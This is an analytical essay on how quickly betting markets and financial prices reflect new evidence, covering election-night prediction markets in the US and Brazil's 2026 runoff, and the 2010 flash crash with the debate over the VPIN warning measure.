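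Bloomberg argued that the gamblers did not understand the count and that their bets moved much larger markets in the same direction. Some analysts did cite the odds at the time, including Wells Fargo's head of equity strategy, who explained the jump in share futures by saying that "betting polls now favor Trump".

But two markets can move together because traders in both are watching the same news. DeHaven and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between PredictIt's price and an index of the dollar against major currencies, but cautioned that they could not identify the exact causes of that night's market moves. Shares are especially hard to interpret because they rose again the next day as Biden recovered. The economists found that share futures tended to rise as the outcome became more certain, whoever was ahead, so the late-evening jump may have partly reflected relief at an apparently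 clear result.

Bloomberg acknowledged that gamblers also had good reason to raise Trump's chances somewhat. The polls had overstated the Democrats by an average of 4.2 points, compared with 1.3 points historically. Florida's result was informative because the state processes most of its postal votes early.

Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence needed to be. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. New evidence multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if Trump is winning than if he is losing. Raising Trump's chance from 31% to 50% takes a ratio of 2.2, and raising it from 31% to 79% takes 8.4. A poor result for Biden in Florida might justify the first move. The early leads in Michigan and Pennsylvania could add little, because Trump was likely to have them whether he was winning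 or losing. A price near 50% is therefore much easier to defend than one of 79%. Measuring the overshoot precisely would require a minute-by-minute projection of the 2020 count.

PredictIt was slow in the weeks that followed. On 22 November, two days after Georgia certified Biden's victory there, a contract on that victory still cost only 88 cents. Singh attributes this to traders who believed Trump's claims of fraud. His evidence is that a contract on Trump winning by at least 280 electoral votes cost 8 cents, more than contracts on narrower wins. A pro-Trump television channel had suggested that he might really have won by 282. PredictIt's limit of $850 per trader on each contract made it harder for better informed people to correct such prices.

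### A fast and correct answer in 2024

Polymarket's implied probability of a Trump victory reached 95% before midnight on election night in 2024, according to *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?* (Cutting, Hughes-Berheim and colleagues, 2025). The AP declared him the winner at 5:34 a.m. The exact time the probability reached 95% is uncertain because the paper takes that figure from social media posts and uses daily prices in its own analysis.

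The gap of more than five hours overstates the market's advantage, because the AP waits until the trailing candidate has no realistic chance of catching up, which is a stricter standard than 95%. The New York Times' live model, which projected the result from the votes reported so far, would be a fairer comparison. If that model was also close to 95% by midnight, Polymarket was reflecting public evidence promptly rather than anticipating it. Daily prices are not detailed enough to show whether Polymarket moved before the model did.

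The best trade data cover the weeks before the count. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, studied Kalshi's election trades from 4 October to election day, when buyers spent $114 million. They scored forecasts by the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. In the national race, Kalshi, Polymarket and two other betting sources scored 0.166 to 0.185, while three poll-based models scored 0.241 to 0.252.

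Those scores mostly show that the markets leaned towards Trump while the models were close to even. One election cannot establish which was better calibrated. Crane and Strumpf also found that Kalshi beat the models in all seven battleground states. But Trump won all seven and the polls had underestimated him across them, so these results are closer to one success than to seven.

The markets' starting point helps explain their speed. That autumn, they gave Trump about a 55% to 60% chance of winning, 5 to 10 points higher than the models did. Moving from there to 95% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of roughly 13 to 16. A Brexit trader who gave Leave a 10% chance needed a ratio of 171 to reach the same level. Given similar evidence, a market that starts closer to the right answer will reach 95% sooner.

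Crane and Strumpf attribute the markets' accuracy to profit-motivated traders. On Kalshi, people with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the politics of their home areas did not predict which candidate they backed. PredictIt's limit on stakes may have weakened this effect in 2020. But Betfair had no such limit that year, and its price swung to 79%, so a market with profit-motivated traders does not always react sensibly on election night.

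### Representative data and independent sources

The early count was a better guide in 2024 than in 2020. Fewer people voted by mail, and analysts could compare each county's results with those from 2020, when voting by mail had also been common. Trump improved on his 2020 result in most of the country, so the first counties to finish counting gave a fair idea of the rest.

The same markets can be quick on one night and slow on another. In the first round of Brazil's 2026 election, the eventual leader was ahead from the first update of the count, and Kalshi and Polymarket passed 0.9 about an hour before Coelho's projection did. The markets were late in the runoff three weeks later, when the early count was unrepresentative.

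To correct for an unrepresentative count, an analyst needs to know which votes it contains and how those voters usually vote. The Brexit forecasters had an expected result for every area. VNS used the wrong baseline for Florida. No election before 2020 had involved postal voting on that scale, so even a careful trader would have had to guess how far the remaining votes would favour Biden.

Comparing several signals helps only if they draw on different evidence. Kalshi and Polymarket had similar accuracy in 2024, but traders on both followed the same polls and then the same count. If that count had been as misleading as the one in 2020, both prices could easily have been wrong.

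## Brazil's presidential election of 2026

In the first round of Brazil's presidential election, on 4 October 2026, Flávio Bolsonaro won 47.03% of the valid vote and President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won 45.16%, according to Xinhua's *Voting ends in Brazil's presidential runoff after 2-hour extension* (2026). Neither had a majority, so they met in a runoff on 25 October, which Lula won by 51.79% to 48.21%. Kalshi and Polymarket were quick in the first round but late on the night of the runoff.

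On the morning of the runoff, Polymarket gave Bolsonaro an 81% chance. Landymore (2026), in *"Prediction" Markets Were Comically Wrong About the Brazilian Election*, objected that polls had shown a tight race. But a small lead in the polls can justify fairly lopsided odds. The final polls had Bolsonaro ahead by 1.6 points, and if polls typically misjudge the margin by three points, Lula had about a 29% chance. Coelho adjusted the polls for past errors in several ways and estimated Lula's chance at between 16% and 39%. Over the preceding two weeks, the markets had given Lula 18%, near the bottom of that range. The polls missed the margin by 5.2 points, more than in any other presidential runoff since 2002.

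### Replaying the count

For each of the 499,205 polling sections, Brazil's electoral court publishes the votes, the minute when the voting machine printed its tally sheet, and the second when the court received it. The running national total closely matched the sum of the sections received so far, so Coelho could work out which results were public at any minute. Coelho compared these records with every trade on the two markets, 92,182 on Kalshi and 379,943 on Polymarket. Between 16:30 and 22:30, traders exchanged 19.1 million Kalshi contracts and 46.4 million Polymarket shares, so thin trading is unlikely to explain the delay.

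Auld and Linton had to rely on estimates of how each area would vote in the Brexit referendum, whereas every section in Brazil had voted on the same two candidates three weeks earlier.

Lula won 49.0% of the first-round votes cast for the two finalists, so if turnout stayed the same, he needed to gain slightly more than one point nationally to win the runoff. Suppose he gets 47% in the first towns to report in the runoff. If he got 44% in the same towns in the first round, he has gained three points there, and the same gain everywhere would give him 52% nationally, even though he trails in the early count. The method compares each town with itself, so it doesn't matter whether the early towns lean left or right. The projection can still be wrong if the towns that report late have swung differently.

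Coelho's own projection therefore estimates the swing (the change since the first round) locally where it can. When a municipality has 2,000 votes counted, the projection gives equal weight to the municipality's swing and its state's swing. With more votes, the municipality's swing gets more weight.

Arvor worked live from municipal totals, which do not identify the sections they include. It compared each municipality's total with its first-round total at the same stage of counting. This works if neighbourhoods report in a similar order in both rounds. Arvor described itself as favourable to Bolsonaro, so its projection of a Lula win went against its stated preference.

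Other live projections in Brazil, including Probitas' *Apuração do 2º turno 2026 ao vivo* (2026), used the same idea. Apuração 2026's *2º turno ao vivo* (2026) compared individual sections and described tests of its model on past elections. In a presidential race decided by two to four points, the winner's chance typically passed 95% with about 15% of the vote counted. The 2026 runoff's margin was in that range, and its count reached 15% at around 19:50, more than half an hour before the markets settled above 0.9.

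### After the count resumed

The court stopped publishing results at 17:07, for reasons described below, and resumed at 19:00. At 19:15, with 1.6% of sections in, Arvor projected that Lula would win 52.8%, with a 90% band from 51.2% to 54.3%. On a bell curve, a 90% band extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side, so one standard deviation was about 0.94 points. Lula would lose only if the projection was too high by more than 2.8 points, or about three standard deviations. Coelho therefore puts the probability of a Lula win at 0.998.

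| Source of the probability | Above 0.9 for good | Above 0.99 for good |
|---|---|---|
| Arvor's live projection | 19:15 | 19:15 |
| Arvor's projection, band doubled | 19:30 | 20:34 |
| Arvor's projection, band tripled | 20:23 | 20:55 |
| Section-level projection, errors as in 2018 | 19:56 | 20:18 |
| Kalshi | 20:24 | 21:00 |
| Polymarket | 20:24 | 21:02 |
| State-level extrapolation | 20:36 | 20:49 |
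| Extrapolation from the national total | 20:43 | 20:51 |

By 20:24, 46% of sections had reported. Arvor's band contained the final result in all 53 of its updates that night, but those updates all came from a single count, so they are weaker evidence than 53 separate counts would be.

Traders were considering more than the national total. *Lula Edges Ahead in Brazil's Resumed Count* (Silva, 2026) reported that Lula led by 50.05% to 49.95% at 19:44. Bolsonaro then took the lead and kept it until about 20:24, by up to one point, while Lula's price rose from 0.65 to 0.90. *Bettors Back Lula at 91%, Expect Close Finish* (Mendoza, 2026) reported that both markets had Lula at 91% at 20:20, when 0.8 points separated the candidates in the official count. Traders evidently expected the remaining votes to favour Lula, but took much longer than Arvor to become confident of it.

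Between 19:06 and 20:24, people accepting standing offers on Kalshi bought 2.19 million Lula contracts at an average of 78 cents. They made 20.7 cents per contract after fees, but only because Lula won. To test whether those prices were bargains at the time, Coelho also valued each purchase at the probability a benchmark gave at that moment. With Arvor's projection as the benchmark, purchases from 19:15 had an expected profit of 18 cents per contract, or 3.8 cents with the band tripled. On Polymarket, about $9,300 of Lula shares were typically on offer within two cents of the best price, and sellers kept adding more.

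### How much uncertainty the prices implied

A crossing time describes only one moment, so Coelho also asked how uncertain a trader would have to be for the price to make sense throughout the night. Call the projected lead M and the standard deviation of the final margin σ, both in percentage points. The chance that the projected leader wins is

price = Φ(M/σ),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability using the bell curve. Suppose a projection has Lula ahead by four points with a standard deviation of two. His lead is two standard deviations, and Φ(2) is 0.977. If the market price is only 0.70, the formula can run backwards. A probability of 0.70 corresponds to 0.524 standard deviations, so σ must be 4/0.524, or 7.6 points. The price then implies 3.8 times as much uncertainty as the projection does.

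For the actual runoff, the median ratio against Arvor's projection was 3.7 on Kalshi and 3.9 on Polymarket. No value of σ fits the minutes when the market favoured Bolsonaro and the projection favoured Lula, so Coelho treated σ as infinite in those minutes. A median can include them and still be finite.

The ratio cannot show which part of a trader's reasoning differed from the projection. In the example, a trader who accepted the standard deviation of two points but expected a lead of only one point would also pay about 0.70.

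The ratio also depends on how accurate the projection was. Against Coelho's section-level projection, it was about 8.5 if the projection's errors were as small as in the 2022 runoff, but 2.1 if they were as large as in 2018. A 90% band based on the 2022 errors was too narrow, excluding the final margin in 43% of minutes between 17:07 and 21:30. In 2018 the finalists had won only 75% of the first-round vote, against 92% in 2022 and 2026, so more of the runoff vote came from supporters of eliminated candidates and was harder to predict. The errors in 2026 were closer to those of 2022, but nobody could have known this beforehand.

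Even 2.1 may be too high. The 2018 records lack receipt times, so Coelho had to simulate the order of counting. In tests on 2022 and 2026, the simulation understated the true errors by a factor of 1.1 to 2.9. If it did the same for 2018, the ratio could be between about 0.7 and 1.9, and a trader who used 2018 as a guide might not have been overcautious. The case against the markets therefore depends mainly on Arvor's projection, which was public, and on the 2022 runoff, which was the more recent guide.

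### Two hours without new results

Both campaigns had asked for more voting time that afternoon, Lula's citing reduced bus services and Bolsonaro's citing power cuts and heavy rain. Just after 17:00, when voting was due to end, a Supreme Court justice extended it to 19:00. Xinhua reported that the extension applied only to polling stations that were still open. Nery (2026) reported in *TSE paralisa contagem de votos após decisão de Zanin de estender votação* that the electoral court's display had reached 0.25% of sections at 17:06. It then did not change for almost two hours.

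Hardly anyone voted in that time. Jornal de Brasília's *Só 0,03% do total de votos foram registrados após as 17h* (2026) reported 34,300 votes after 17:00, and Lula won by 4.43 million, so voters had settled the outcome before the suspension began. Machines had printed 69% of the tally sheets by 17:05 and 95% by 17:10. Officials posted copies at the polling places and gave others to party observers. Taken together and compared with the first round, those sheets showed Lula about 3.5 points ahead, almost exactly his final margin, but nobody gathered them in one place. Brasil de Fato's *TSE retoma apuração dos resultados do segundo turno; acompanhe* (2026) reported that the court itself did not start receiving sheets again until 19:00.

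From 18:10, Arvor published photographs of tally sheets sent in by volunteers, and by 19:00 it had 77 from 26 municipalities. The only figure it reported was Lula's share of the votes on them, 43%, from which a viewer could easily have concluded that he was losing. However, he had won 40% in the same sections in the first round, and a gain of about three points implied a national share of 52.0%. The volunteers had chosen where to photograph, so the sample could have been misleading, but the estimate was within 0.2 points of the result. Arvor's live stream had only 228 views.

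Lula's price was 0.25 at 17:05 and 0.34 by 17:30. It reached 0.44 only in the last minutes before the court resumed publishing. The people accepting offers sold more Lula contracts than they bought, so the rise came from other traders raising the prices of their standing offers.

Judging these prices against the printed sheets would be unfair, because no trader could read the sheets in bulk. Traders had much less to go on in the results already public, which showed Lula on 57.7%. Of the 1,225 sections in those results, 776 were abroad, and Apuração 2026 warned that voters abroad do not indicate how the country will vote. Arvor's method made no projection with less than 1% counted.

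Using section records published later, Coelho estimated that the public results gave Lula a probability between 0.57 and 0.92, depending on the assumed errors. The prices were below this whole range, but most of these estimates ignore the polls, which favoured Bolsonaro. Adding the polls lowers the highest estimate from 0.92 to 0.87, a middle one from 0.68 to 0.47, and the lowest, which assumes errors as large as in 2018, from 0.57 to about 0.33. That last figure is within the range where prices moved, so a careful trader could have defended those prices. The main delay in those two hours was in collecting the evidence.

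### When the markets did as well or better

On runoff night, the state-level extrapolation was about as slow as the markets. If half of a state's votes have been counted and Lula has 45% of them, the method predicts 45% for the whole state. If the other half comes from the state capital, where he gets 57%, his true share is 51%, and the projection reaches that figure only as the capital reports. By this method's probabilities, buyers of Lula contracts on Kalshi had an expected profit of only 0.3 cents, so the prices would have looked roughly right to anyone using it.

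In the first round, the markets beat Coelho's more elaborate section-level projection. At the start of the evening, market prices implied a 68% to 69% chance that Lula would finish first, in line with the polls. Bolsonaro led from the first published results at 17:23, and the market-implied probability that he would finish first passed 90% at 18:28, with 28% counted. The projection put it at only 62% at that point and did not pass 90% until 19:30. From 17:25 to 21:30, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the eventual leader, a measure that penalises confident errors heavily, was about 90% for the markets and 79% for the projection.

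That projection was at a disadvantage because its error estimates came from the change between 2018 and 2022, when the left had fielded different candidates. Traders also had to cope with stale national results, because the national file did not update between 18:49 and 20:05, although the state files did. By then the markets had passed 0.9.

To compare election nights, Coelho calculated the ratio of implied uncertainty using each projection's actual errors that night. These ratios rely on hindsight, so they should not be compared with the 3.7 for Arvor, but they are calculated the same way for every election.

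| Election | Market's implied uncertainty divided by the model's |
|---|---|
| Brazil, runoff 2026 | 7.2 |
| Brazil, runoff 2022 | 5.8 |
| Brazil, first round 2026, after 5% counted | 0.6 to 2.1, depending on the stage |
| Romania, runoff 2025 | 0.8 to 1.8, depending on the model |
| Peru, runoff 2026, first 22 hours | 0.94 |

The Romanian result is the most informative of these because the early count there was also misleading. George Simion led the published count from when 2% of precincts had reported until 42% had, but Nicușor Dan won by 7.2 points. While Simion was ahead, Dan's probability of winning on the markets stayed between 0.74 and 0.92. It rose above 0.9 for good within a minute of Dan taking the lead. A model that compared each precinct with its first-round vote had passed 0.9 between seven and 25 minutes before the markets did. A second model, based on where each eliminated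 candidate's voters went, passed 0.9 at about the same time as the markets.

Peru's ratio is harder to interpret because a median near one can hide a period of bad values. The 22 hours include the time when Fujimori's price fell to 0.26. A day later her price rose above 0.89 and stayed there while her opponent led the count, until she regained the lead on 11 June. The 2022 Brazilian figure comes from a tiny market that traded about $70,000 over the whole day.

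Coelho also compared the markets with the New York Times' live model on the night of the 2024 American election, after adjusting for their different starting points. The markets were more confident than the model in six of the seven battleground states, and less confident in Georgia and in the national race.

### Possible reasons for the delay

Coelho offers four explanations for the runoff but could not test any of them. The first is that traders used a coarse model, such as the state-level extrapolation. This fits the timing after 19:00 and explains why the same markets were quick in the first round, when the early count was representative and a coarse model was good enough. But the match in timing does not show that traders used such a model, and the Romanian case suggests that they can recognize a misleading early count.

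Traders may also have been cautious because the first round was a poorer guide to the runoff in 2018. From 19:10 to 19:30, prices were within about 0.1 of the projection that assumes errors as large as in 2018. They then lagged it by 0.1 to 0.2 until 20:20, so this caution explains the start of the delay better than the rest of it.

Traders could have missed the best evidence because of the language barrier and restrictions on access to the markets. Arvor published in Portuguese for a small audience. In April the Brazilian government had ordered internet providers to block 27 prediction platforms, including Kalshi and Polymarket, though people reportedly still reached them through private networks. Brazilians who understood the count may therefore have traded less, but the trade records do not show where traders were. Language alone is a weak explanation, since Romania's count was not in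 English either.

Trading costs explain the least. Kalshi limits how much one person can hold, and there was a real risk of a disputed result. Bolsonaro refused to concede and asked for the election to be annulled, according to PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026). But that risk could explain a price of 0.72 at 19:30 only if traders saw about a 28% chance that he would succeed. The price was 0.99 by about 21:00, and nothing in the vote count could have made a successful legal challenge so much less likely in 90 minutes.

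The traders' prior probably contributed as well. Combining an 18% prior chance of a Lula win, a typical polling error of three points, and Arvor's first projection gives Lula a 98% chance, so a trader who fully trusted Arvor had little reason to hesitate. A trader who doubled Arvor's band out of caution about an unfamiliar website would have arrived at only 58%. Without the prior, the doubled band still gives 93%. A strong prior and moderate distrust could therefore together justify a price not far above 50% at 19:15, though neither could alone. They explain prices at 20:00 less well, because the prior should have mattered less as more results came in.

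## The US flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost about 1,000 points. No news explained the fall or the recovery. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, point out that anyone who compared only the day's opening and closing prices would have missed the event.

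On the nights of the Brexit vote and the Brazilian runoff, prices were slow to reflect what voters had already decided. In the flash crash, prices moved very fast in a direction that made no sense, and the delays were in the public data feeds and in finding out what had happened.

### An order to sell 75,000 contracts

The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index. Its final value depends on the index's level on a set date, so investors use it to bet on the whole share market or to insure against a fall. One contract was worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 at the time. The E-mini trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), and its price usually moves a few thousandths of a second before share prices do.

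The exchange keeps an order book, which lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Suppose it contains offers to buy 300 contracts at 1,100 points, 400 at 1,099.75 and 500 at 1,099.50. Someone who sells 1,000 contracts at once uses up the first two offers and part of the third, so the price falls by half a point. If each offer were for a tenth as many contracts, the same order would use up all three and push the price much lower. Traders call a market liquid if they can buy or sell large amounts without moving the price much.

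Liquidity had been falling all day as investors worried about the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a large investor began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The regulators' final report, quoted at length in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues), did not name the investor. According to CNNMoney (2010), press reports widely identified it as the asset manager Waddell & Reed.

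The investor used an algorithm that set its sales target at 9% of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, regardless of price. The rule used trading volume as a sign of liquidity, but volume also rises when the same contracts change hands repeatedly. If two firms trade the same 1,000 contracts between themselves ten times in a minute, they add 10,000 to the volume, and the algorithm sells another 900 even though no lasting buyer has appeared.

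Few traders were willing to hold the contracts for long. Kirilenko and colleagues found that intermediaries, the firms that buy from sellers and usually resell soon afterwards, never held more than 6,000 contracts between them. The fastest, high-frequency traders, behaved much as they had on the previous three days, tending to buy when the price was rising and sell when it was falling. Slower market makers normally did the opposite, but their pattern changed during the crash.

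Waddell & Reed disputed that it had disrupted the market. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* quotes a company statement that its trades were only 1% of the day's volume and that the market normally absorbed orders of this size easily. The full-day figure is misleading because the order made up about 9% of trading while it was running. The order also produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year. The company's better argument is that it and others had made sales of similar size before, so size alone cannot explain the crash.

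Aldrich and colleagues used a simulation to test whether heavy selling could cause a crash without any news. Two simulated high-frequency traders followed recent price movements, while the other traders placed orders at random. When the random traders accounted for half the activity, the price moved by 5% within about a minute in 53 of 100 runs. Tilting their orders towards selling, to imitate the large order, raised this to 68 runs. When they accounted for 80% of activity, it happened in no runs without the tilt and two with it. The results suggest that the large order was most dangerous when few ordinary investors were trading, but they depend on assumptions about how the fast traders behave, so they cannot prove what happened on the day.

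### Single shares after the index turned

The times in the table come from the official reports and from Aldrich and colleagues, who also give Menkveld and Yueshen's estimates of when the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index stopped moving together.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The large sale begins |
| 2:41 to 2:42 | The price starts to fall very fast |
| 2:42:45 | Old prices start to appear among current ones in the public trade feed |
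| 2:44:27 | The prices of the E-mini and the fund stop matching |
| 2:45:28 | CME pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | E-mini trading resumes |
| About 2:45:48 | Prices turn clearly upwards |
| 2:46:18 | Late reports in the trade feed start to carry a warning flag |
| 2:49 | Accenture shares trade at one cent |
| 2:53:33 | The prices of the E-mini and the fund match again |
| By 3:08 | The E-mini and most shares are close to their earlier prices |

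By the time trading in the E-mini paused, buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts and had 40,000 left to sell.

Some share prices were still collapsing after 2:47, by which time someone watching only the index would have thought the worst was over. Shares in the consulting company Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. Exchanges later cancelled such trades.

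These absurd prices came from offers that nobody expected to be accepted. Some market makers had to quote buying and selling prices even when they didn't want to trade, and they could do this by offering to buy at a cent and sell at an enormous price. Once other traders had withdrawn their offers, only these "stub quotes" remained. Many small investors had also left stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell automatically if a share falls to a chosen price, and their shares sold at whatever price was available.

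An index can easily miss the collapse of a single stock, because a company with a weight of 0.1% can lose its entire value and lower the index by only 0.1%. The damage on 6 May was uneven, according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate futures and shares respectively. About 86% of securities never fell as much as 10% below their 2:40 p.m. price. Of the securities with trades cancelled after falls of 60% or more, about 70% were exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares or other assets and trade like single shares.

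### What traders saw on their screens

An E-mini trader could see the price and size of each trade and the offers within ten price steps of the last trade. The trader could not see who was buying or selling, or that one investor still had tens of thousands of contracts to sell. This made it hard to tell whether the selling came from someone acting on bad news or from an algorithm following a volume target.

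Share traders had a further problem because the public feed, which combines prices from all the exchanges where a share trades, can arrive later than the private feeds that exchanges sell directly to customers. Rules forbid exchanges from sending data to private customers before sending it to the public feed, but the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had done so. WatersTechnology's *NYSE Pays SEC $5 Million Settlement Over Datafeed Timings* attributed this to a shorter internal path for one private feed and a software fault in the system supplying the public one. The differences were mostly milliseconds but sometimes reached seconds.

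During the crash, NYSE quotes for a number of shares arrived late, according to two earlier reports that Aldrich and colleagues cite. A delay of 20 seconds might hardly matter in normal trading, but the E-mini lost nearly 5% in about three and a half minutes, an average of 1.4% a minute. A share falling at that speed would lose almost 0.5% in 20 seconds. Anyone relying on late quotes would have thought NYSE buyers were offering more than they really were.

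Delays in trade reports were a separate problem. Brokers and private trading venues can match buyers and sellers away from the exchanges, and in 2010 they had up to 90 seconds to report each trade. Aldrich and colleagues examined these reports for SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500. Off-exchange trades made up 18% of its volume that day. From 2:42:45, some of the reports showed prices from several seconds earlier, and the delay grew steadily until it reached 90 seconds. The rules did not require reports to be marked as late until that point.

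For about three and a half minutes, these stale inputs therefore looked like current prices. Because other trades arrived on time, the reported price of SPY jumped rapidly between the old and new levels. Aldrich and colleagues counted the quarter-second intervals that day in which SPY's highest and lowest reported prices were more than 50 cents apart. They found 878, all after 2:42:45. None of the other 33 days they checked had more than one. Rule changes cut the reporting limit to 30 seconds in 2010 and 10 seconds in 2013.

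The regulators concluded that data delays were not the primary cause of the crash, but Aldrich and colleagues suggest that the delays may have made it worse. A market maker whose computer receives two different prices for the same fund cannot be sure which is right, and might sensibly stop trading until it knows. That would remove offers to buy when sellers most needed them. However, the delays could equally have been a symptom of heavy trading, if it left some firms behind with their reports.

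The timing supports the regulators' account of how the crash began, because the rapid fall started before the reports of SPY trades went wrong. The evidence on the recovery is less clear. In their introduction, Aldrich and colleagues write that prices recovered immediately after the late reports began to carry flags at 2:46:18. Their detailed analysis puts the upturn about 30 seconds earlier, when the misleading reports briefly stopped. They call the idea "preliminary and tenuous", and testing it would require knowing which feeds the trading firms used and when their algorithms withdrew.

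The published VIX, an index that estimates how much investors expect share prices to swing over the next month, appeared to peak more than an hour after the crash. The index is calculated from the prices of options (contracts that give the right to buy or sell at a set price). Andersen and Bondarenko (2011) explain in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* that many options had become hard to trade, which changed the set of prices used in the calculation. With a consistent set of options, the index peaks exactly when share prices hit bottom, so the whole lag came from how the published index was calculated.

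### Did VPIN give a warning?

Soon after the crash, the researchers David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara reported that a measure they had developed, the "volume-synchronized probability of informed trading" (VPIN), had given a warning. Market makers lose money when they trade with people who know more than they do. These informed traders tend to be on the same side, so market makers may take unusually one-sided trading as a sign to withdraw.

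To calculate VPIN, an analyst divides trading into blocks of equal volume, however long each takes to fill. If V is the size of a block, and Bᵢ and Sᵢ are the contracts in block i that buyers and sellers respectively were in a hurry to trade, then over the last L blocks

VPIN = (1/L) × Σ |Bᵢ − Sᵢ| / V.

For example, three blocks of 1,000 contracts might have 700 buys and 300 sells, 450 buys and 550 sells, and 200 buys and 800 sells. Their imbalances are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.6, so VPIN, their average, is about 0.37. The E-mini calculations used blocks of 40,000 contracts and averaged over 50 blocks, about a normal day's trading. VPIN updates more often when the market is busy, which should help it keep up with fast events.

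In *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'*, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010) reported that VPIN had risen in the hours and days before the crash. They proposed a contract based on VPIN that would let market makers monitor and insure against the danger. In a 2011 article, they added that VPIN had reached its highest level in the E-mini's history by 2:30, two minutes before the large sale began.

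Andersen and Bondarenko reconstructed the measure from E-mini trades going back to January 2008. They agreed that it had risen that day, from below 0.40 in early trading to about 0.53 just before the crash. But it had been above 0.53 on 26 earlier days, about once a month, so an alarm at that level would have sounded many times without a flash crash. The measure reached its record high only after the crash. Its exact value also depended on where the first block began. Andersen and Bondarenko tried 400 starting points, which gave values from 0.52 to 0.56 at 2:30, and none produced a record before the crash.

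Their deeper objection was to how the original method identified buying and selling. It treated all the trades in a minute as buying if the price rose during that minute and as selling if it fell. If the price was unchanged, it reused the previous minute's label. The result therefore depended heavily on how many minutes a block took to fill. Andersen and Bondarenko demonstrated this with one sequence of trades, totalling 1,000 contracts, at different speeds.

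| Trading speed | Minutes needed, including part-minutes | Counted as buys | Counted as sells | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Twice as fast | 3 | 300 | 700 | 0.4 |
| Three times | 2 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Four times | 2 | 800 | 200 | 0.6 |
| Six times | 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 1 |

The trades are the same in every row, yet the measured imbalance ranges from zero to its maximum. If a coin toss decided whether each minute counted as buying or selling, the expected imbalance would also vary, from about 0.25 with ten equally busy minutes per block to 0.5 with two and 1 with one. Between 2:40 and 2:55 on the day of the crash, each 40,000-contract block filled in less than a minute, so VPIN was bound to rise sharply whether or not the trading was one-sided.

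Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, who invented the measure, replied in a paper also titled *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2012) that their critics had attacked "a methodology we do not advocate". Their *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World* (2012) had recently introduced another way of separating buys from sells, and they argued that it suited fast markets better.

Andersen and Bondarenko tested the new version of VPIN in a 2013 revision of their paper and found that it had exceeded its pre-crash level on 49 earlier days, so that level was even less unusual than the original version's. They also found, in *Assessing Measures of Order Flow Toxicity via Perfect Trade Classification* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2013), that a traditional rule applied to individual trades identified buys and sells more accurately than the new method. The complaint about methodology is therefore weaker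 against the revised paper than against the earlier draft. VPIN did rise before the crash, but the evidence that it gave a usable warning is weak.

Other indicators had similar problems. Aldrich and colleagues found that offers to sell far outnumbered offers to buy in the half hour before the crash, but the same was true on several days in late April and early May. Most of the excess was at prices well away from the current one, and such imbalances had almost no relation to price changes over the next few seconds. American authorities later accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of placing orders at those distant prices that he did not intend to fill.

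Andersen and Bondarenko found a more promising pattern when they averaged the blocks' imbalances with their plus or minus signs kept, so that buying and selling could cancel out. This average showed selling increasingly outweighing buying from about 1 p.m. until the end of the crash, and it changed little with the starting point. However, they warned that it might only describe price changes already under way. None of the measures they compared, including volume and the VIX, gave clear warning of such violent price swings.

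Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues (2014) simulated a market and checked their findings against real orders. They concluded that detailed order data, combined with prices, could reliably signal a high likelihood of a flash crash about a minute ahead. That is enough time for an automatic rule to respond, but very little for a person.

### The five-second pause

CME already had an automatic rule to interrupt one specific cause of crashes, chains of stop-loss orders. A falling price can trigger these orders, whose sales push the price lower and trigger more of them. After each trade, CME's system checked whether the latest price would start a chain that pushed the E-mini outside a permitted range of six points, or about 0.6%, in either direction. If so, it paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set the price at which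 trading resumed.

The rule stopped trading at 2:45:28, about four minutes after the rapid fall began, when most of the fall in the index had already happened. When the E-mini reopened, its price stabilised and soon began to rise. The regulators credited the pause with preventing a further cascade. This is plausible because each sale had been using up some of the few remaining offers to buy, and the pause let buyers add offers while no trading took place. The auction then matched those buyers with the waiting sellers at one price.

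The large sale makes this explanation more convincing. The investor kept selling after the price turned, until about 2:51. It sold around 40,000 contracts in the five and a half minutes after the pause, compared with 35,000 in the 13 minutes before it. Prices rose while this investor was selling faster, so the main change must have been in how much other traders wanted to buy or sell.

It is harder to show that the pause caused this change. Aldrich and colleagues found that prices kept falling for about 15 seconds after trading resumed. Bargain hunters might have started buying anyway, because the market had fallen so far without news. The pause could also have helped indirectly, by giving firms time to catch up with their late trade reports. These explanations are hard to tell apart with only one crash to study.

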